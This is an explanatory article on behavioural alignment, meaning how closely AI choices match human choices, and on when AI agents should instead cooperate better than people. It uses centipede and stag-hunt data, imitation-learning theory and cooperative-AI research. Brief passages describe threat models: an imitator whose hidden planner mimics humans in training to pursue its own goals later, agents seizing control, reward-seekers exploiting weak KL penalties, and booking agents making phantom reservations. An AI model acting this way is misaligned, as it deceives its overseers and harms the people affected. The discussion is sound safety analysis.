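# Behavioural alignment as a goal: when AI systems should behave as people do

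## What it means for an AI system to match human behaviour

Behavioural alignment is the degree to which an AI system's choices resemble the choices people make in the same situation. Suppose a person and a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text how to continue a text) each get ten pounds to divide with a stranger. If the model divides the money much as people do, its behavioural alignment on that task is high. Researchers increasingly use language models as stand-ins for human participants in surveys and economic experiments, where a close match is the goal. A close match is less clearly desirable in an agent that actually bargains or shares resources, because people often cooperate less well than they could, and a system that matched them perfectly would do no better.

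### Two meanings of one term

Researchers use almost the same term for two different things. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) use "behaviour alignment problem" for the problem of creating an agent that behaves as a human wants. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) use "behavioral alignment" for the similarity between models and humans. They distinguish this in a footnote from the usage in safety research, where alignment means compliance with human preferences and values. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) complained in *The Empty Signifier Problem* that "alignment" itself lacks a shared definition, and they collected competing interpretations, ranging from human wants and intentions to communication norms and the avoidance of suffering.

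From here on, behavioural alignment means similarity to people's choices, as in Binz and colleagues' footnote. Value alignment means acting in line with what people want or value, whether or not they act that way themselves. An AI secretary that forgets appointments as often as people do has high behavioural alignment but poor value alignment, because its users want it to remember.

The two senses of alignment are nearly the same under one reading of "what a human wants". Kenton and colleagues admit that this phrase is vague. It could refer to one person, a company or all of humanity, and it could mean instructions, expressed intentions, informed preferences, well-being, societal values or revealed preferences. Revealed preferences are wants that an observer infers from conduct, so a system with those as its target would end up close to copying people. On the other readings the two senses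 differ, because conduct can fall short of what people intend or value.

Behavioural alignment draws on an older distinction between descriptive claims, which are about how people behave, and normative claims, which are about how they should behave by some stated standard. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) contrasts the behaviour people endorse with the behaviour they exhibit. Behavioural alignment is descriptive, so a system can score highly even if the human choices it matches were poor.

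To judge that, one needs a standard. Three matter most for social dilemmas, situations in which each person gains by not cooperating though all would be better off if all cooperated:

- Equilibrium play is a set of choices from which no player could gain by changing alone (a Nash equilibrium).
- The group optimum is the set of choices that gives the players the highest total payoff.
- Endorsed behaviour is what people, informed and on reflection, say one should do.

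All of these are called "normative", even though they can conflict. Shapira and colleagues apply the word to cooperative, fair responses that human raters approve of, but they also treat closeness to Nash equilibrium as a sign of a normative shift. In a social dilemma, these two standards favour opposite choices.

### One game, several targets

The centipede game shows how much the standards can differ. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) compares eight language models with people in a six-move centipede game. Two players, A and B, take turns over a pot that starts at 40 points and grows by 40 at every step. On each turn, a player can either take, which ends the game and gives them 75% of the pot and the other player 25%, or pass, which gives the other player the next move. If B passes at the sixth and last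 step, both players get nothing in the zero-end version and split 280 points equally in the fair-end version. The two versions are otherwise identical.

The human data come from an experiment by an overlapping team, reported in *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, 164 people played the zero-end game and 162 played the fair-end game. Everyone played twice, with a different partner the second time. The last two columns below show the share of games that end at each step, which the team estimated with a statistical model that pools both rounds.

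| Step | Who decides | A gets | B gets | Zero-end games ending here | Fair-end games ending here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 30 | 10 | 20% | 22% |
| 2 | B | 20 | 60 | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | A | 90 | 30 | 26% | 11% |
| 4 | B | 40 | 120 | 16% | 10% |
| 5 | A | 150 | 50 | 7% | 10% |
| 6 | B | 60 | 180 | 4% | 3% |
| Nobody takes | – | 0 or 140 | 0 or 140 | 1% | 25% |

We can work out what purely self-interested players would do by backward induction, which starts at the last step. At step 6, B can take 180 or pass and get 0 (140 in the fair-end game), so B takes. A can foresee this, so at step 5 A takes 150 rather than passing and ending up with 60. By the same reasoning, B takes 120 rather than 50 at step 4, A takes 90 rather than 40 at step 3, B takes 60 rather than 30 at step 2, and A takes 30 rather than 20 at step 1. Both versions of the game therefore end at step 1, with 30 points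 for A and 10 for B. For this result, each player must be selfish and must also expect the other to be selfish and to reason the same way.

Yet both players do better if one of them takes at step 3 or later. If A takes at step 3, A leaves with 90 instead of 30 and B with 30 instead of 10. In the zero-end game, the combined total is highest, at 240 points, when the players pass five times and take at step 6. In the fair-end game, it is highest when they pass every time, at 280.

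People do something in between. Zero-end games ended most often at step 2 or 3, and very few got past step 5. In the first round, fair-end games had two peaks, one at the first step and one at the equal split. In the second round, the share of these games that ended immediately fell from 30% to 15%, and the early peak moved to step 2. The shares in the table imply that an average pair earned about 110 points in the zero-end game and about 150 in the fair-end game. Equilibrium play would have earned them 40.

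Part of the variation comes from differences between players. Before the game, participants made six choices about how to split money with another person, which were used to score their social value orientation, or how much weight they put on others' gains. The later paper gave social value orientations to language models to bring their play closer to people's. Pairs with no prosocial member stopped at step 2.92 on average, and pairs with two stopped at step 3.43. The participants were English speakers from an online platform, two-thirds of them living in the UK, who played for a couple of pounds at most, so an AI system that matches human play in this game matches the play of this particular group.

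Endorsed behaviour is harder to determine, because the experiment recorded what participants did, not what they thought one should do. One might guess that most people would endorse the equal split in the fair-end game. The zero-end game is harder to guess, because its group optimum pays B three times what A gets, and someone who cares about equality might well object. The payoffs don't show what people endorse, so researchers have to ask. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports doing so for the dictator game, where one player divides a sum and the other has no say. Approval peaked at an even split, 5 on a scale that runs to 10, whether or not a language model acted for the giver. People actually give less. The human benchmark in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) is 28% of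 the sum.

So even before we consider what people endorse, an AI agent playing as A has three possible aims: always take at step 1, always pass, or take at step 1 in about one game out of five, as people do.

### Measuring the resemblance

Saponara and colleagues compare language models with people by mean absolute error. For each of the six steps they find the probability that a player takes, given that the game has got that far. They subtract the human figure from the model's, ignore the sign, and average:

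$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{n=1}^{6}\left|\,p_n^{\text{model}} - p_n^{\text{human}}\right|$$

A difference of zero from the human shares in the table would be a perfect match. A player who always takes, which is the equilibrium strategy, is off by 0.49 in the zero-end game and 0.79 in the fair-end game. A player who follows the group optimum is off by 0.38 and 0.21, respectively. Neither strategy describes people well, though the group optimum comes fairly close in the fair-end game.

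A low error on this measure may only mean that a system's probabilities stay near the middle. An agent that flips a coin at every step is off by only 0.17 in the zero-end game, because the human probabilities climb from about 0.2 to about 0.9 and are rarely far from 0.5. The eight language models, in their default state, averaged a larger error of 0.32, even though the coin does not model human behaviour.

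Correlation measures whether a model's probabilities rise and fall with people's. Shapira and colleagues use the Pearson correlation between the probability a model assigns to a choice and what people did. In games of many rounds, every history is unique, so they compare the model's probability with a single decision, coded 1 or 0. In one-shot games, many people face the same problem, so they compare it with the share who made the choice. Correlation doesn't measure whether the model's probabilities are close to people's. If people cooperate 20%, 40% and 60% of the time in three games and a model cooperates 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, the correlation is 1, but the mean absolute error is 40 percentage points.

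Binz and colleagues score a model by the probability it gave to each choice a person made. They take the negative logarithm of each probability and average over choices, so lower scores are better. A choice the model gave 80% scores 0.22 and one it gave 1% scores 4.6, so confident misses are penalised heavily. They ran this on Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from behavioural experiments with almost 26 million responses from 208,021 people. The best model scored 1.557, which corresponds to a typical probability (a geometric mean) of about 21% on the response the person gave.

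The result of any measure depends on whether it is applied to the group's average, the spread across individuals, or the rule by which a person responds to others. An invented example shows how a model can match people on one of these but not another. Ten people play a repeated social dilemma with partners who cooperate half the time. Two of the ten always cooperate, two never do, and six copy whatever their partner did last. Copying is a strict form of conditional cooperation, which means cooperating to the extent that others do. Ten copies of each of two models then play the same game. In the coin-flip model, every copy decides whether to cooperate by tossing a coin each round. In the mixed model, two copies always cooperate, two never do, and six toss a coin.

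| | Cooperation overall | Individual rates | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | two at 100%, two at 0%, six at 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Coin-flip model | 50% | all ten at 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Mixed model | 50% | two at 100%, two at 0%, six at 50% | 50% | 50% |

Both models match the average exactly, and the mixed model also matches the spread. But neither represents how people respond to a partner, and this failure shows only when the partners change. The ten people would cooperate 80% of the time with partners who always cooperate and 20% of the time with partners who never do, while both models would stay at 50%.

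Log-likelihood can show the difference if the model's input includes the history of play. Predicting 50% every time gives an average loss (negative log-likelihood) of 0.69 per choice, while predicting 80% after cooperation and 20% after defection gives 0.50. A predictor whose input also identified which of the ten people was choosing would have a loss of zero, so even a correct response rule for the group leaves individual differences unexplained.

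Some scores reward a lack of variety. Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, examine a "Turing Test" score, which is the chance that a random answer from the model is more common among people than a random human answer. Suppose 60% of people share a sum equally and 40% keep it all. A model that always shares equally gives a more common answer than a random person 40% of the time, while one random person does so against another only 24% of the time. The model scores higher than people do because its answers vary less. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) contains the same warning about a 2024 result from Mei and colleagues, in which a language model's answers scored as more typical of people than people's own.

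Saxena and colleagues measure the distance between the whole distributions of answers given by language models and by people. On two survey questions about household spending, all but two of the models they tested were further from the human distribution than answers spread evenly over the seven options would be.

In experiments, language models have matched people's average behaviour without matching their response rule, which is how they react to earlier events. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) reports that in rock-paper-scissors, people and language models both pick the three moves with nearly equal frequency. But after a loss, many of the models make the same kind of switch more than 60% of the time, while people follow a mixture of habits. In a public goods game run by Bin Tareaf, four players decided each round how many of 20 points to put into a common pool. In the first round, eight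 of eleven models came close enough to the human average to count as equivalent. None did by the end of the game, after the players had had time to react to one another.

The centipede players reacted to each other too. In the fair-end game, 42% of participants passed more often in the second game than in the first, and 20% passed less often. In both versions, among players who ended the second game themselves, those whose partner had ended the first game were far more likely to change their play. Saponara and colleagues' prompts to the language models describe a single game, so their comparison cannot measure how players adjust from one game to the next.

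## The case for matching people

The main arguments for behavioural alignment as a goal are that an AI system behaving as people do could stand in for them in research and training, would be easy for them to anticipate, and would be unlikely to do anything that no person has ever done. These arguments depend on different kinds of resemblance, and some of them support a goal other than resemblance.

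### Standing in for people

A simulated pupil that trainee teachers practise on has to make the mistakes that real pupils make. A beginner adding 1/2 and 1/3 may well answer 2/5, by adding the tops and then the bottoms. A simulated pupil that correctly answers 5/6 gives the trainee nothing to correct, and one that answers 3/7 is no more useful, because there is no misunderstanding behind the answer for the trainee to find. Similarly, a medical student learning to take a patient's history needs a simulated patient who forgets to mention a herbal remedy, because some real patients do.

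Stand-ins for a whole population must also reproduce people's errors. The organiser of a centipede game might want to replace the zero ending with the fair ending, and test the change on stand-ins first. Stand-ins that play the equilibrium take at step 1 in both versions, so the change appears to do nothing, though human pairs earned about 40 points more with the fair ending. Stand-ins that aim for the group optimum happen to show the right gain, but they earn 130 points more than human pairs in both versions, and with the fair ending they always reach the equal split, which only a quarter of human pairs reached. The organiser could not learn from either kind how many human pairs would still stop at step 1.

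One objection to using models as stand-ins for people is that it is circular. Checking that a stand-in makes the same errors as people in a new situation requires data on people in that situation, which the stand-in was supposed to replace. A good match in other situations is weak evidence of a match in the new one. In Bin Tareaf's public goods game, most of the models matched people in the first round, but none did by the end.

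However, checking a stand-in takes less human data than doing without one. A researcher can try twenty versions of a policy on stand-ins and then run the two most promising with people. If the stand-ins were wrong, the human trial will probably show it, and the researcher will be left with a poor shortlist. Researchers can also hold back whole experiments from a large collection such as Psych-201 and test a model on those. This argument works well for screening, but much less well for a policy that nobody can pilot, because there would be no human results to check the stand-ins against.

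The argument also applies only to systems meant to represent people, so it is not a reason to make an assistant as forgetful as its users.

### Being easy to anticipate

People spend their lives predicting other people. They know roughly when another driver will let them in, how long a colleague takes to reply and what counts as an insulting offer. If an AI agent behaves as people do, they can use this knowledge from the first meeting. If it behaves differently, even if it behaves better, they have to learn its habits, and could make serious mistakes while they do. A self-driving car that brakes at the slightest doubt might be careful and still get hit from behind, because the driver following it expected it to go.

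One can test this argument with the stag hunt, a standard coordination game. Two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare without consulting each other. If both hunt stag, each gets 4. A hunter who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0. Suppose people hunt stag 60% of the time and an AI agent is about to play with one of them.

| Agent's policy | Agent expects | Person expects | Pair expects |
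|---|---|---|---|
| Always hunt stag | 2.4 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Always hunt hare | 3.0 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| Copy people (stag 60% of the time) | 2.64 | 2.64 | 5.28 |

An agent that cares only about its own payoff should always hunt hare, and one that cares about the pair's total should always hunt stag. Copying people's mix of the two is best by neither measure. If the agent hunts stag with probability $q$, its expected payoff is $3 - 0.6q$ and the pair's is $4.2 + 1.8q$. Both are linear in $q$, so each is highest when the agent makes the same choice every time. Other payoffs would change the slopes, but a mixture could still at most tie with the better of the two fixed choices.

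The agent does need to know that people hunt stag 60% of the time. If they did so more than 75% of the time, hunting stag would give the agent a higher payoff than hunting hare. If they did so less than 37.5% of the time, hunting hare would be better even for the pair. An agent that predicts people well can choose accordingly, and it gains nothing further by behaving like them.

A defender of the argument could fairly complain that the table holds people's behaviour fixed, when the whole point was that people would anticipate the agent. So suppose that the person knows the agent's policy and wants the highest payoff for themselves:

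- If the agent always hunts stag, the person does too, and the pair gets 8.
- If the agent always hunts hare, the person also hunts hare, and the pair gets 6.
- If the agent copies the human mix, stag is worth 2.4 to the person and hare is worth 3. The person hunts hare, the agent is often left alone with the stag, and the pair gets 4.2.

The human-like agent now does worst of all, because consistency makes an agent easy to rely on in this game, and people do not play it consistently.

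Resembling people still helps an agent when someone first meets it, before they have learned how it behaves. Experiments with human and AI partners, covered in a later section, can test how long this advantage lasts.

Matching people also helps if the 60% results from a rule. Perhaps people hunt stag on clear mornings and hare on misty ones, and 60% of mornings are clear. An agent that follows the same rule always makes the same choice as its partner. It expects 3.6 and the pair expects 7.2, more than in any row of the table. This is probably the best case for human-like behaviour in an agent, but the agent has to match how people respond to circumstances. Matching only how often they hunt stag earns much less. An agent that predicted the person's choice each morning and picked the best reply would also make the same choices as one that followed the rule. It would do well even where the best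 reply is to do something different, such as waiting at a narrow doorway when the person steps forward. An agent that copied the person would step forward too.

In one setting, similarity itself makes cooperation possible. Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma (the standard two-person social dilemma) each submit a computer program to play for them, and each program can read the other. If both submit the same program, one that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, neither gains by switching to a program that defects, because the other program would then defect too. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023) points out that such full transparency is rare in practice, and studies players whose programs receive only a measure of how different they are. This could matter for AI agents that deal with each other, but a person who faces an AI agent usually has no such measure,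 and the agent can't inspect the person's policy either.

### Staying within known conduct

The argument from restraint is that a system that imitates a person won't do what that person wouldn't do. Much of machine learning already copies people. In *How common is imitation?*, Paul Christiano (2016) gives the examples of object recognition systems, which copy human labellers, and translation systems, which copy human translators. Arbital's *Against mimicry*, a post from Christiano's blog on AI control, considers the pure case of a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and then does it. A copycat won't make an elaborate plan to seize power unless its user would do so in its place. This rules out most catastrophes in a simple, easily understood way.

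Cohen and Hutter (2025) make a strong version of the argument in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. Nobody has ever taken total control of humanity, and very few people who managed it would then accept human extinction. A system that did both would be a terrible imitation of a person, so this kind of disaster should become less likely as imitators get better. They contrast imitators with agents that plan over the long term and learn by reinforcement, a method that rewards an agent for its results. Training makes those agents more competent, but nothing in it favours human-like ways of succeeding.

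*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* gives a broader version of the argument. If people can bring about a good future, then sufficiently human-like machines probably can too. If people can't, the prospects are poor whatever anyone builds.

Critics reply that human decisions come partly from planning, so a system that learns to imitate them has to learn something about planning. David Krueger's 2019 post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* raised this worry. As Cohen and Hutter reconstruct it, "achieve this goal optimally" is often a simpler rule than "achieve this goal as a person would". A learner that prefers simple rules might therefore learn the first rule, and achieving a goal optimally may involve taking control of everything that could interfere.

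Cohen and Hutter answer that a learner capable of taking over the world could also tell human plans from optimal ones, because even very thorough human effort looks nothing like seizing all available resources just to be sure. The learner also has to fit all of its data, and "people act like people, except in these few contexts, where they plan optimally" is a clumsy explanation of how people have behaved. They are less certain about a different scenario, in which a planner inside the system imitates well during training so that it can pursue its own goals later. They expect training to gradually remove such a planner, because it only allows the imitation to go ahead, but they admit that this argument is not conclusive and that some network architectures complicate it.

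These replies seem reasonable for a very good imitator. The harder question is how much restraint remains when the imitation is only fairly good.

### Small errors and long tasks

When a machine cannot do what a person does, the closest imitation can be a bad one. *Against mimicry* gives the example of a person who stacks some blocks in about three seconds in 95% of trials, while in the other 5% the pile collapses. A robot can drop the blocks just as the person does, but it needs ten seconds to stack them. We want the robot to stack them slowly and successfully, but the person never stacks slowly, so a robot that always succeeds never matches the person's behaviour. A robot that always fails matches it 5% of the time, which makes it the best mimic by this measure and by several others that researchers might use.

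Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* suggests a way round this. The person performs the task while trying to pass for the machine, the machine tries to pass for the person, and a second AI system guesses which is which. With the blocks, the person would presumably slow down to ten seconds, a pace the robot could copy. But the machine can learn only what both of them can do in the same way, so if the person can only walk and the machine can only crawl, the machine won't learn to move at all.

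Even when a machine can copy each step almost perfectly, its errors may build up over a long task. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that this follows from how imitators learn. An imitator trains on situations that the demonstrator got into, but its own actions determine which situations it meets. After one mistake, it may be in a situation that no demonstration covered, where it is more likely to make another.

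The classical bound appears in Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Let $T$ be the number of steps in the task. Let $\varepsilon$ be the imitator's average error rate per step in the demonstrator's situations. If no step can cost more than 1, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon,$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the imitator's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ is the demonstrator's. The square has a simple source. The imitator has $T$ chances to make a first mistake, each with a probability of about $\varepsilon$, and a first mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps.

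If an imitator slips once in 1,000 steps and never recovers, it gets an average of 0.055 steps wrong in a 10-step task and about 4.9 in a 100-step task. Making the task ten times as long therefore produces roughly ninety times as many errors. If the imitator recovered immediately after each slip, the averages would be 0.01 and 0.1.

This matters for the argument from restraint because the imitator is least reliable in situations furthest from the human behaviour in its data. Suppose that early in a long negotiation, an agent makes an odd remark that no human negotiator in its data made. The other side reacts in a way that the data don't contain either, and from then on the agent is guessing what a person would do.

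The bound describes a worst case, though some problems do reach it. If a demonstrator could recover from a mistake within a few steps, error can grow only in proportion to $T$, provided that the imitator also learns what to do after its own mistakes. To teach this, Ross and colleagues let the learner act, ask the expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches, add the answers to the training data and retrain. Roboticists still use the method, and *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it as a standard remedy for compounding errors.

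Later theory is more favourable to imitation in some cases and less favourable in others. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) study learners that train on the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrator's choices. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy grows only linearly with the length of the task. If the demonstrator's choices are partly random, it can grow with the square of the length, unless mistakes are easy to recover from. Both results assume that the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy. Unfortunately, a population of people looks random to an imitator, since people act differently in the same situation. For example, at the same step of the centipede game, some players take and others pass.

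Where actions are continuous, as in steering, the problem can be much worse. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that an imitator's error in use can exceed its error on the demonstrator's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. The result applies when the demonstrator and the imitator both follow smooth rules with no randomness, and it holds even in systems that settle down by themselves after a disturbance. More complex policies, such as ones that commit to several actions at a time, can avoid the problem, and so can sufficiently varied demonstrations. Bargaining games and written conversation involve discrete choices, for which the known growth is at worst polynomial.

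### Asking when unsure

An imitator could also defer to the demonstrator before it drifts. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that keeps many hypotheses about how the demonstrator behaves and reweights them whenever it sees the demonstrator act. At each step, it gives every action the lowest probability that any hypothesis with substantial weight assigns to it. Where these hypotheses differ, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator hands the decision to the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

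In their toy example, a travel agent arranges restaurants for three fussy clients, who leave if the recommendations clearly stop following their tastes. At one point, the leading hypotheses gave a certain kind of restaurant probabilities between 11% and 44%, so the imitator would choose it without asking for help only 11% of the time. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked for help an average of about 490 times per run, or roughly 4% of the times a client needed a restaurant, and no client left.

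Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that, with high probability, events that are extremely unlikely when the demonstrator acts stay unlikely when the imitator acts. This result comes closest to formalising the argument from restraint, but the guarantee is loose. Making an event a thousand times rarer under the demonstrator lowers the limit on its probability under the imitator by a much smaller factor. The proof also requires the demonstrator to be among the imitator's hypotheses, which the researchers concede is unrealistic in many contexts. Finally, it requires an action to have the same effects whoever chooses it, which fails if people treat an AI partner differently from a human one.

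Developers sometimes train an imitator further. Those behind the leading language models of 2024 first trained them to predict text and then used reinforcement learning, with a penalty for straying too far from the original predictor. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that this penalty may restrain an agent very little in unfamiliar situations. A sensible predictor can't rule out much in those situations, so it gives some probability to actions that the people it learned from would never take. If it gives such an action one chance in a thousand, an agent that takes the action one time in a thousand incurs no penalty. An agent seeking reward can take such actions more often and incur only a modest penalty, especially if the behaviour is simple to describe. When the team trained a language model of the period in this way, they found some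 evidence of the effect, and the results were bad but not catastrophic. They propose starting from an imitator that asks for help, though they had no practical version to test at the time.

### What a perfect copy would still do

Even if all these technical problems were solved, a perfect imitator of people would lie, cheat and lose its temper as often as they do. If one in a thousand people in a certain position would steal from a client, a perfect copy of the population that handled a million clients in that position would steal from about a thousand of them. This doesn't affect Cohen and Hutter's conclusion, which is about extinction, but that conclusion falls far short of showing that an imitator would behave well.

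People may also behave worse in circumstances that the record of human behaviour barely covers. A commenter on the post *Just Imitate Humans?* worries that people are not safe in extreme or unusual situations, and that imitations of them wouldn't be either. An AI system can easily end up in an unusual situation. For example, it might hold a million conversations at once, which no person has ever done. *Against mimicry* suggests asking what the user would do if they were operating the system by remote control. That makes the question clearer for a single decision, but it doesn't supply any experience of having so much influence.

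A developer could respond by recording only careful and honest demonstrators, and the proofs about restraint would apply to them just as well. In the centipede game, choosing prosocial players would help a little, since they kept the game going slightly longer. But choosing good examples requires a standard other than how people behave. Restraint may not need human-like motives either. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* discusses the fear that AI systems with alien drives will act catastrophically once they are powerful or meet unfamiliar inputs. It argues that this is less worrying than some people think, mainly because developers don't have to build systems that pursue long-term outcomes.

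A system that copies people copies their limits as well as their vices. In the zero-end centipede game, perfect copies of the human players would miss out on more than half of the available points. *Against mimicry* proposes raising these limits by having the system imitate a person who has help from other AI systems, which could make it much more capable. But the more help that person has, the less people can rely on their past experience of one another to predict what the system will do.

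## The case for cooperating better than people do

If people fail to reach an outcome that all of them would prefer, as many of the centipede players did, an AI system that copies them fails in the same way. It can also fail far more often, because a developer can run the same agent in millions of deals, while an overcautious person spoils only their own. How much people lose this way varies by situation, as a later section shows.

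### Looking for joint gains

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sets out a research programme based on this view, with the aim of helping people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. One of its examples is a driver who wants to cross several lanes of busy traffic. Another driver would make room, but only if the first could promise not to stay in the lane. Without a way to make that promise, both are worse off. On a larger scale, countries prepare too little for pandemics, partly because they can't agree on how to share the cost and partly because each may break its promises in a crisis.

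Opportunities to cooperate may be common. There are 144 distinct games in which two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes, and in the vast majority of them the players have some interest in common. But this count doesn't show how often people meet each kind of game.

Dafoe and colleagues also argue for starting early, because cooperation depends on established norms and precedents, and the first AI agents in wide use could lock in poor ones. But they don't want designers to ignore how people behave. Self-driving cars that did well among other autonomous vehicles have struggled with human drivers, who assert themselves by inching forward at junctions.

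Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that it is not enough for each agent to behave well separately. They imagine three rival booking systems that learn to make phantom restaurant reservations so that their own users always have a table. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing systems raise prices to meet demand that doesn't exist. Every system has met its objective, but hundreds of people can't dine out while tables stand empty in restaurants that are officially full. The researchers therefore replace the question "what do humans want?" with two others: which arrangements last once all parties have adapted to each other, and how does a society select the good ones?

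"Solipsistic" here means designing a system as if the world will not react to it. This criticism also applies to imitation. Records of people bargaining with each other don't show how people will respond once the imitator joins in. If sellers discover that an agent gives in as often as a tired buyer does, they will start to ask for more.

A sufficiently capable system might predict these reactions. Trivedi and colleagues reply that a new system creates unprecedented situations, and that people also react to being predicted. These points show that the system's predictions will be imperfect, but it could still do much better than one that copies people. Trivedi and colleagues also reply that even a correct prediction doesn't make a decision legitimate to people who had no say in it.

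They also reject the idea that competition will produce cooperative agents on its own. Competition can do this when the same partners meet repeatedly, recognise each other and have reputations to protect. But AI agents often deal with strangers or through intermediaries, and their owners can retrain them or hide behind shell companies.

### Which optimum?

Whether an agent cooperates better than people depends on the standard used, and standards can conflict even in a simple game. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In equilibrium both players defect, because each gets more by defecting whatever the other does. The group optimum is for both to cooperate, which gives a total of 6.

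A third standard comes from the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull, who described an agent they called *homo moralis* in 2013. This agent cares partly about its own payoff and partly about what it would get if everyone acted as it does, an idea they took from Kant's ethics. If $\pi(a,b)$ is the payoff from doing $a$ when the partner does $b$, its utility is

$$u(a,b) = (1-k)\,\pi(a,b) + k\,\pi(a,a),$$

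where $k$ is the weight on the moral part, from 0 up to 1.

If the partner is sure to cooperate, cooperating scores 3 on both counts, so its utility is 3. The utility of defecting is $5(1-k) + k$, or $5 - 4k$, so the agent cooperates if $k$ is above 1/2. If the partner is sure to defect, the utility of cooperating is $3k$ and that of defecting is 1, so the agent cooperates if $k$ is above 1/3.

When $k$ lies between 1/3 and 1/2, this produces a strange result. An agent that must pick one act outright defects against cooperators and cooperates with defectors. Cooperating costs it 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, and a moderate moral weight is enough to cover only the smaller cost. With conditional cooperation added, the game has rules for every possible pattern:

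| Rule | Against a sure cooperator | Against a sure defector |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise own payoff | Defect | Defect |
| Maximise the total payoff | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Do what the partner does | Cooperate | Defect |
| *Homo moralis* with $k = 0.4$ | Defect | Cooperate |

Disagreement about the standard can also make cooperation fail. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) considers developers who train agents to maximise different measures of welfare. Each measure may be reasonable, in that it treats the players impartially and never picks an outcome if another would make someone better off and nobody worse off. Suppose two firms share a machine, and one schedule is worth 9 to the first firm and 3 to the second, while another is worth 5 to each. An agent that maximises the total insists on the first schedule, and one that maximises the smaller payoff insists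 on the second. If they never agree, both firms get nothing, even though two selfish agents might well have settled.

### Training a model on a formula

Developers can at least make the standard explicit. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) did this by fine-tuning GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, into two versions. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. One version learned to maximise its own payoff, and the other learned the *homo moralis* utility with $k = 0.5$.

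Every training example was a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before replying. A strategy specifies what to do when moving first, how to answer cooperation and how to answer defection. The researchers drew random payoffs and assumed that partners cooperate 33% of the time when moving first, 28% after cooperation and 11% after defection. These figures are what the 112 participants in an earlier experiment by Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger expected of one another, on average. The researchers then computed the best strategy and wrote out the reasoning that led to it. Each agent trained on 400 such examples. In most of them, other motives, such as altruism, would have led to a different answer.

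In one example, each player gets 81 if both cooperate and 38 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 90 and a lone cooperator gets 34. A selfish second mover always defects, since 90 is more than 81 and 38 is more than 34. If the second mover has a 28% chance of cooperating after cooperation and an 11% chance after defection, a selfish first mover expects $0.28 \times 81 + 0.72 \times 34 = 47.16$ from cooperating and $0.11 \times 90 + 0.89 \times 38 = 43.72$ from defecting, so it cooperates.

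With these payoffs, the moral formula gives a different strategy. Moving in turn makes *homo moralis* a conditional cooperator, which cooperates first, returns cooperation and punishes defection. Two copies that cooperate get 81 each, so the moral part of the formula favours returning cooperation. The moral part doesn't affect the response to defection, because a copy that opens with cooperation never gives its partner a defection to answer. The agent's response to defection therefore depends only on self-interest, which leads it to defect.

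### How the agents behaved

Lu and colleagues tested the models on six prisoner's dilemmas and two kinds of game that were not in the training data. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest money with another, who can return a share of the proceeds or keep everything. In the ultimatum game, one player offers an equal or unequal split, and both get very little if the other rejects it.

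| Choice | People | Untuned GPT-4o | Self-interested agent | Moral agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates when moving first | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Cooperates after cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Cooperates after defection | 6% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Invests | 44% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Returns a share | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Offers an equal split | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Accepts an unequal split | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

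Untuned GPT-4o cooperated far more than people did, but its rate of cooperation varied little with the payoffs. When moving first, people cooperated between 18% and 43% of the time, depending on the payoffs, while the model cooperated between 94% and 100% of the time. The model also predicted that others would cooperate much less than it did. In contrast, OpenAI's small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini, from 2025, almost never cooperated in these dilemmas.

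Instructions alone did not produce the intended behaviour. When the researchers told GPT-4o to be purely self-interested, it still returned cooperation almost every time. After fine-tuning, it no longer did so, as the table shows.

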